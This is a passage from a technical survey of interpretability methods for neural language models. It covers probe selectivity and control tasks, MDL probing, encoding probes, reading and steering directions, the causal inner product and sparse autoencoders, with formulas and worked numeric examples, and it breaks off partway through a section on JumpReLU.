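Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always have the tag for verbs, for example. Nothing about grammar helps with this control task, so a probe has to recognise words and memorise their tags. They defined selectivity as

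$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The experiments used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 percentage points.

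Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise, rather than because it represents grammar better.

One argument for using complex probes is that the most capable probe gives the best estimate of how much information about a property the activations contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method and its critics, reports this argument from work by Pimentel and colleagues. But the activations may contain almost everything about the input, which would make the estimate rather uninteresting. People who use linear probes usually want to know how easily a property can be read.

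Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that ease directly. They imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, and ask how many bits the first must send for the second to reconstruct them. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of labels with no model. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on:

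$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, and $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and the first 10 take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those 10 gives each later label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 90 take 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits. If another probe predicts at chance until it has been trained on 50 labels and then also reaches 0.9, the first 50 take one bit each and the total is about 58 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, so their final accuracy would not show that the first needed much less data.

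A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the bits for the labels. Voita and Titov applied it to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
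| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took far more bits. Code length was also more consistent across probe designs. Of the ten designs compared at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real ones.

An older control, probing a network with random weights, usually gives surprisingly high scores. In Voita and Titov's tests, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with randomised weights above the embeddings. The lengths of the online codes differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) applied this control to a small modern model and found that probes on a fully re-initialised copy kept only about 40% of their relative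 accuracy.

Control tasks have drawn objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probed a model by prompting it and got 74.48% on random tags, which would make its probe the least selective, although its other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because the control task depends on recognising words and the network's activations help with that. Belinkov adds that assigning each word a random label makes sense for properties of words, but the equivalent for whole sentences is less clear.

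One answer is to design a control around the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make a failing run succeed when patched into it. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position cannot explain any advantage the real probes have over it. That advantage averages 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

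### Information the model does not use

A probe can pass all these controls and still read something that plays no part in the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still sometimes predict the property from the models' activations.

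The evidence on whether models use what probes find is mixed. Belinkov recounts that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to edit activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues instead removed whatever linear probes could read about a property, a technique covered in the section on subspaces. They found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when the property was easy to read.

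A probe's accuracy can still predict some of a model's behaviour. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) fine-tuned models to attach new labels to subjects based on facts the models already knew, then tested them on subjects left out of the fine-tuning. The labels could be, for example, one made-up word for mammals and another for molluscs. Across 11 models and 70 kinds of fact, the models generalised better where a linear probe had read the fact more accurately before fine-tuning. Their mistakes also resembled the probe's. For "snail", one model gave the label that matched the probe's wrong answer. This is a correlation, but the probes were probably reading information connected to what the models do.

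### The Encoding Probe: predicting activations from properties

Probe accuracies for different properties are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the speaker's identity affects the activations more, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of possible answers.

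In *Beyond Decodability* (EMNLP, October 2026), Shen, Bentum and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. Their Encoding Probe is a regularised linear regression that predicts the activation from named properties. They measure its error as the fraction of the activations' variance left unexplained. To find out what one property contributes, they remove it, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises, which puts all properties on the same scale.

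On this measure, speaker identity contributed less than either acoustic or phonetic properties in the original wav2vec2, although it was easier to decode. In the upper layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing phonetic properties made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers with moderate accuracy, although the information occupied a very small part of the activation.

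The method is especially useful when properties are correlated. Many words nearly always appear in one grammatical category, so a probe for "noun" may be detecting the specific word rather than its category. Suppose a regression on both word and category leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. If removing the category leaves this at 40% and removing the word raises it to 55%, the category adds nothing beyond what the word supplies. If removing the category raises it to 45%, the category contributes something of its own. When two properties overlap heavily, removing either one may change little because the other carries much of the same information, so removing both together is also useful.

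Shen and colleagues ran this comparison on BERT, an early transformer for text, and on two versions of wav2vec2. Removing grammatical properties always raised the unexplained variance, even with word information still in the regression, and removing word information raised it more. This is evidence that the models represent some grammar beyond the identity of words, but its strength depends on how well the regression captures word identity. They used 100-dimensional word vectors, and the grammatical labels might partly supply information about word identity that those vectors leave out.

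A property's apparent contribution also depends on how many dimensions are used to describe it. When the researchers compressed the word vectors to 25 dimensions, the number they used for acoustics, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. It is therefore safer to compare one property across models than to rank different properties within a model. Like ordinary probes, the Encoding Probe finds only associations, so it cannot establish what information a model uses.

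Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use the same reversal, predicting activations from variables, to examine what a successful linear probe implies about geometry. They point out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough random network. In a simulation with two underlying variables, probes on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once it had about 100 units. Predicting the activations from the variables distinguished trained from untrained networks much more clearly. At 1,024 units, the two variables explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, 78% in a trained network's, and 99% in those of a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Pretrained vision models fell between the untrained network and the one trained with the penalty.

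A model can represent a property well and still score low in this direction. The regression is linear, so a property laid out along a curve scores low. A single property also can't explain more variance than the strongest principal component, so if that component explains 5%, even a perfectly isolated property will explain at most 5%. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the score as a fraction of this maximum. The correction matters a great deal for language models, where any one concept probably accounts for only a small share of the variance in the activations.

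## Concept directions, and why the best reader is not the best lever

When the Encoding Probe predicts activations from a single yes-or-no property, with no penalty on large weights, its weights equal the mean difference. A linear probe trained on the same examples gives a different vector. Papers often call either one "the direction" for the concept, but the two can point in quite different directions. This matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour as well as read its activations.

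### Directions from labelled examples

With $\mu_1$ for the average activation of the examples that have the concept and $\mu_0$ for the average of those that don't, the mean difference and its direction are

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad v = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert}$$

If the averages are (2, 5) and (1, 2), the mean difference is (1, 3). The examples don't have to come in pairs, but pairs that differ only in the concept keep topic and style from affecting the result. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker note that several well-known steering methods use the mean difference, including contrastive activation addition and the work that identified a "refusal direction" in chat models.

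A researcher without labels can take the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} v^\top \Sigma_h\, v$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This finds the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 3), the two classes are equally large, and activations within each class vary independently along the two coordinates with variances 1 and 9. The first principal component is then about (0.07, 1.00). Without any concept in the data it would be (0, 1), so it mostly reflects the noise.

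Another method takes matched pairs, computes the difference $d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ for each, and uses the principal component of these differences, which is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$. Taking differences helps because it removes whatever the two texts in a pair share. But if two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the sum is 2 along the first coordinate and 8 along the second, so the method picks the second, even though the change along it goes up in one pair and down in the other. Averaging the differences cancels that change and gives (1, 0). Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts this average, which here would delete the change that the two pairs share. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which end means "more of the concept".

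### Directions from the output

Directions can also be found from the model's output. At the last layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product with a token's row is that token's logit, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Each row is therefore a direction for one token. The logit lens applies the same final step to activations from earlier layers. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and the tokens it returns for early layers are often meaningless.

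Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, correct for the change of coordinates. They measure how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

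The average runs over positions $t$ and $t' \ge t$ in 1,000 prompts. Averaging matters because a single prompt's derivatives also reflect the particular way that prompt uses a concept. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token at layer $\ell$, and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

To see what the correction does, suppose that the later layers copy the first coordinate into the second and otherwise change nothing. Then

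$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a token with the unembedding row (0, 1) gets the direction (1, 1). The logit lens would read only the second coordinate and miss what is still waiting in the first.

In one experiment, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored high in the Jacobian lens just before the answer. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equally large component along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

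For many concepts, they also computed a vector similar to the mean difference, by recording the activation after "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 lens vectors captured only 6–7% of such a vector's variance. Swapping only this part, scaled up to a standard size, brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same size. Most of what distinguishes a concept's activations can therefore have little effect on whether the model names that concept. The remainder may still affect other behaviour, since the lens selects specifically for effects on output words. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports failing to reproduce the method on a much older and smaller model.

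### Adding a direction and removing one

Additive steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + a\,w$$

where $w$ is a direction of length one and $a$ is the strength. A negative $a$ pushes away from the concept. The researcher chooses the layers and positions, and the rest of the model runs as usual on the altered activations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built software for steering, give an example in which a happiness vector led a model to describe the death of someone's dog as "a very special and joyful occasion". The vector evidently raised the happiness of the text without regard to whether happiness was appropriate.

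This edit changes any linear reading $u \cdot h$ by $a\,(u \cdot w)$. Steering therefore shifts the reading of every concept whose reading vector is not perpendicular to $w$, and the shift grows with $a$.

To remove a direction, one subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 2, so projecting out $w$ subtracts $2w$ and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $w$. Projection moves each activation by its own component along $w$, whereas adding a fixed negative multiple of $w$ moves every activation by the same amount. After projection, nothing can be read along $w$, but other directions may still contain information about the concept.

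### Filters and patterns

Consider how to choose the best reading direction. A score $w \cdot h$ separates two classes well if their average scores are far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. The usual measure is

$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}}$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero shows that $d'$ is largest when $\Sigma_W w$ is proportional to $\Delta\mu$, so

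$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

This is the Fisher discriminant, or linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It gives less weight to coordinates where the activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance, its AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and no other score has a higher AUROC. In that case, logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction.

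In the earlier example, the mean difference is (1, 3) and the within-class variances are 1 and 9. The discriminant is therefore (1/1, 3/9) = (1, 1/3), which is 53 degrees away from the mean difference. Its $d'$ is 1.41 and its AUROC is 0.84, compared with 1.10 and 0.78 for the mean difference. The second coordinate differs more between the classes, but it is so noisy that the discriminant puts three times as much weight on the first.

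Suppose we now use the discriminant to steer an activation from (1, 2), the average without the concept, toward (2, 5), the average with it. The discriminant's score is 2 higher at (2, 5). Adding (1.8, 0.6), which points along the discriminant, raises the score by the same amount but moves the activation to (2.8, 2.6). The probe gives this point the same score as (2, 5), even though the first coordinate has overshot and the second has covered only a fifth of the distance. If later layers rely on the second coordinate, the edit will do little.

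The direction that best reads a concept is also not the best one to remove. Projecting out the mean difference makes the two class averages identical, and in this example a new linear probe can then do no better than chance. Projecting out the discriminant instead leaves enough information for a new probe to reach an AUROC of 0.73.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) contrasts a surgeon, who has to know where in the brain a function originates, with a brain–computer interface, for which an accurate reading is enough. A classifier's weights form a filter that extracts a signal, and they may be large where the signal is absent. Suppose one electrode records signal plus noise and another records only the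 same noise. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the signal. The pattern, which shows where the signal appears, is (1, 0). Someone who mistook the filter for the pattern would wrongly conclude that the second electrode sits over a region involved in the task.

To turn a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data, giving $\Sigma_h w$. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise variance 4, then

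$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same operation turns the discriminant (1, 1/3) into (1.5, 4.5), which points along the mean difference. This is a reason to steer with the mean difference, but it doesn't prove that doing so will work. A pattern shows how activations differ between two sets of examples, and the model may not use all of that difference. Like a probe, a pattern can also pick up a correlate of the concept, such as the familiarity of true statements.

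### One family of directions, at a fixed side effect

Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference and found that the mean difference could steer better. They tested only these two directions, however, and a direction can seem to steer better merely because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between a discriminant and the mean difference, and compared them at an equal side effect on unrelated text. The directions are

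$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, $\Sigma_W$ has little effect and $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction accounts more for noise. Researchers also need the term $\lambda I$ in practice because $\Sigma_W$ has thousands of rows and columns, and it has no inverse when they estimate it from fewer examples than it has rows. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 5, and $\lambda = \tau$ gives roughly (1, 1.29). This direction is 19 degrees from the mean difference and has an AUROC of 0.81, between the two extremes.

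The experiments tested truthfulness on questions and answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment on 2,000 Yelp reviews. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each read and steered at a layer slightly before the middle. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false answer. The effect for sentiment was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

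Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of steering as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they chose a small value of this divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), and worked out how strongly each direction steered at exactly that value.

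In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much nearer the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The contrast was clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60) or positive from negative reviews (0.63), but adding it still changed the model's output in the intended direction.

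For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. A simple calculation explains much of this shortfall, assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the output. The directions near the probing end had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong, far too little to compensate. The calculation correctly located the best steering range in all six cases.

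The researchers repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model to see whether the result depended on the layer, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering range was closer to the mean difference than the best probing range in 59 of them, and the two ranges did not overlap in 55. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness. The best steering range was also closer in the four cases where they could rotate activations towards the direction, instead of adding it, with the same side effect.

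The evidence is less clear on where between the two ends steering works best. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews had a 27–56% larger effect on another set. But the probe had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When reading and steering used the same short prompts, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ now had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, so the results for sentiment looked much more like those for truthfulness. At some other layers, however, intermediate directions clearly beat the mean difference for truthfulness.

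The difference between the best direction for reading and the best for steering was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question correctly. Steering along this concept's mean difference made all three models say "I don't know" more often, mostly on questions they had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. In Qwen and Gemma, steering along the best probe's direction worked almost as well.

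A fixed budget equalizes how much two interventions disturb neutral sentences, but they may still disturb the task by different amounts. A larger margin for the true answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. And the discriminants come from a formula, so a logistic probe trained on a few hundred examples might behave somewhat differently. Still, the evidence is strong enough that anyone steering with a probe's weights should test the mean difference too.

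### Carrying a direction into another model

Filters and patterns also need different treatment when researchers move them between models. Activations from two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between them on 12,800 neutral texts. Let $M_{A \to B}$ be the matrix that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and $M_{B \to A}$ the matrix for the reverse. A steering vector $\delta_A$ is a movement in A's space, so it goes forward through the first map. A probe $w_A$ has to give B's activations the score that A's would have received, so it uses the reverse map:

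$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^\top\, w_A$$

Suppose B's activations are the same as A's, except that the first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because the same change is now twice as big in that coordinate. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because its weight on that coordinate must be halved to give the same score.

Three models form six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts gives twelve cases. In all twelve, a transferred probe reached 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own, a lower percentage than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases. Swapping the formulas used for probes and steering often ruined the result. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering formula kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC,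 and Gemma's mean differences had almost no steering effect in the other models when transferred with the probe formula.

These results are not strong enough to show that models agree on how to read a concept but not on how to change it. AUROC flattens out near 1, so it understates how much the probes lost in transfer. They kept only 65–79% of their original $d'$, and by that measure they beat steering in 9 cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted text about the two concepts less well than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

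### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) provides a theoretical counterpart to these experiments for the last layer of a language model. According to Lee and colleagues, its result unifies the three claims about paired words such as "king" and "queen", which concern shared differences, probing and steering. Park, Choe and Veitch start with the unembedding vectors, which are the rows of $W_U$. For a concept such as male ⇒ female, they average differences like "queen" minus "king" to get a vector $\bar\gamma_W$. This vector can be used to read the concept, because its dot product with the final activation predicts whether the model will give "queen" a higher probability than "king".

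The vector to add is another one, $\bar\lambda_W$. It should raise the reading of its own concept and leave alone any concept that can vary independently, such as English ⇒ French. It therefore has to satisfy

$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every such concept $Z$. Suppose the reading vectors for two independent concepts are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the first reading by 1 but also raises the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) raises the first by 1 and the second by exactly 0.

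Ordinary dot products between reading vectors mean little here, because one can stretch the space of unembeddings and compensate in the space of activations without changing any output probability. Park and colleagues instead look for a causal inner product, $\bar\gamma_W^\top M\, \bar\gamma_Z$, with the matrix $M$ chosen so that independent concepts come out perpendicular. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

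gives the two concepts an inner product of 0. Multiplying the reading vector (1, 0) by $M$ gives (1, −0.75), the right vector to add. They prove that this holds in general, provided there are enough independent concepts: a causal inner product converts each reading vector into its steering vector.

No one can list all the independent concepts in a language, so they estimate $M$ from the vocabulary. If knowing that a random word is French tells one almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors is a suitable choice:

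$$\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W$$

This rule uses the inverse covariance of the vectors that read activations, while the rule for patterns multiplies a filter by the covariance of the activations themselves. The two rules agree if the concepts vary independently and equally in both the activations and the vectors, because the two covariance matrices are then inverses of each other.

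Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of 27 concepts (all but thing ⇒ part), the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the male ⇒ female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and hardly changed the preference between "king" and "King". *When Language Representations Interact* examined 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and found them largely separable under the same kind of inner product.

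Perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they might seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the geometry appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't, and shows it in random, untrained unembeddings after the same covariance adjustment. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Some of the similarities between related concepts could also come from shared words. If verb ⇒ past and verb ⇒ third person use the same base verbs, their difference vectors share a term and would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if every word's vector were random. The steering tests avoid this weakness because they measure the model's behavior.

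A further problem is that the theory protects the balance between specific pairs of words, not the whole distribution. A vector can leave "king" against "King" unchanged and still make some unrelated word much more likely. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore look for the edit that reaches a given probe score with the smallest KL divergence from the original output. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", since the weights belong to the space of functions that read activations. Their method, dual steering, takes many small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that solve

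$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma \mid \lambda)\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the current activation, $\beta$ is the probe and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The covariance now weights each token by its current probability, so the steering direction changes with the context and as steering proceeds. After "He is my", the ideal edit for male ⇒ female moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged. If the model gives nearly all the probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no information about "mother", and the method needs an added constant to start steering, much like the $\lambda I$ in Sadeghi and Becker's family.

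On Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to text, dual steering preserved unrelated outputs better than adding the same vector directly. The gap was often small when that vector was the mean difference of the activations, although direct addition could still reorder the unrelated outputs. Both theories apply to the final layer, where activations determine the output probabilities directly. Most steering happens in the middle of a network, where nobody has yet derived the right inner product, so researchers have to test how well a direction steers.

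## Sparse autoencoders: learning a dictionary of features without labels

Probes and mean differences need labels, and principal component analysis can find no more directions than the activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and its dictionary usually contains many more vectors than the activation has dimensions. It reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of these vectors. If networks store concepts in superposition, searching for such sums may find the directions they use.

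Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried to avoid superposition by training language models in which very few neurons fire at once. The neurons still had several meanings, because a neuron with more than one meaning can give a lower loss. Suppose one on–off neuron has to help predict four equally common tokens, A to D. If it fires only before A, the model predicts A with certainty and otherwise gives B, C and D a probability of one third each, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires before both A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a second network to decompose its activations.

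### Encoding, decoding and the loss

For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned bias $b_d$, which starts near the middle of the data. Each row of $W_e$ is one feature's encoder vector. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the shifted activation, adds the feature's own bias, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The resulting list $f$ is the sparse code. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's decoder vector. The decoder multiplies each of these vectors by its feature's number in the code, sums the results and adds $b_d$ back. Some papers call the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not match.

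Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

averaged over a large set of activations. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Decoder vectors have to keep a length of one, because otherwise training could halve every activation, double every decoder vector, and lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

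Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied the one with 4,096 features most closely. The loss has no term for words, concepts or the model's output, so a feature's effect on the output is an independent check on what its activations seem to mean.

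### Three vectors in a plane

A dictionary of three vectors in two dimensions is enough to show how the code works and where it breaks. Let

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

These point 120 degrees apart. Suppose the biases are zero and the encoder reuses the decoder vectors, so the activation of feature $i$ is ReLU($d_i \cdot x$). For the input (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). Two dimensions can hold three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

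Now take the input $d_1 + d_2$, which is about (0.5, 0.87). Its true code is (1, 1, 0), but the first feature's reading is

$$d_1 \cdot (d_1 + d_2) = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

By symmetry the second reading is also 0.5, and the third is −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as the input because each active feature lowers the other's reading.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes readings of a feature in general as a signal plus interference from the other active features. It also shows that this interference can help. In small autoencoders trained on data about which words occur together, the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of one word helped reconstruct the other.

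Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the code for $d_1 + d_2$, but the input (2, 0) would then get a coefficient of 4. An algorithm that searched over combinations of features would find the right code for both inputs. Bricken and colleagues decided against such algorithms, partly because of the compute needed to run them on billions of activations and partly because a search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. The model's MLP layers, like the autoencoder's encoder, apply only one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity.

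### Why a feature has two vectors

Most sparse autoencoders learn separate encoder and decoder vectors for each feature, for the same reason that a filter differs from a pattern. The decoder vector has to match what the feature adds to the activation, while the encoder vector has to detect the feature without responding to others that have similar directions.

Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a format that writes data as strings of letters and digits. All three raise the probability of similar next tokens, and their decoder vectors are close together. Their encoder vectors point further apart, which helps stop each feature from firing on the others' inputs. In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*,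 a technical paper from Google DeepMind, start training with the two vectors pointing the same way and let them diverge.

### Deciding which features are active

The L1 penalty grows with each feature's activation, so it also shrinks the features that belong in the code. If a single feature should have strength $a$, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8. Raising $\lambda$ to switch off more features increases this shrinkage. Most later variants are designed to separate choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are.

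TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other activation functions, with 128 features active. At the same squared error, TopK's reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions less than the other functions' reconstructions did.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for every token, however much there is to encode. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, one with candidate activations 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 0.5 and 0.1. TopK discards the 3 and keeps the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ activations per token, so it keeps the four largest in the batch, which are 5, 4 and 3 from the first token and 2 from the second. During training, a token's code therefore depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training,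 a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking across the batch.

JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

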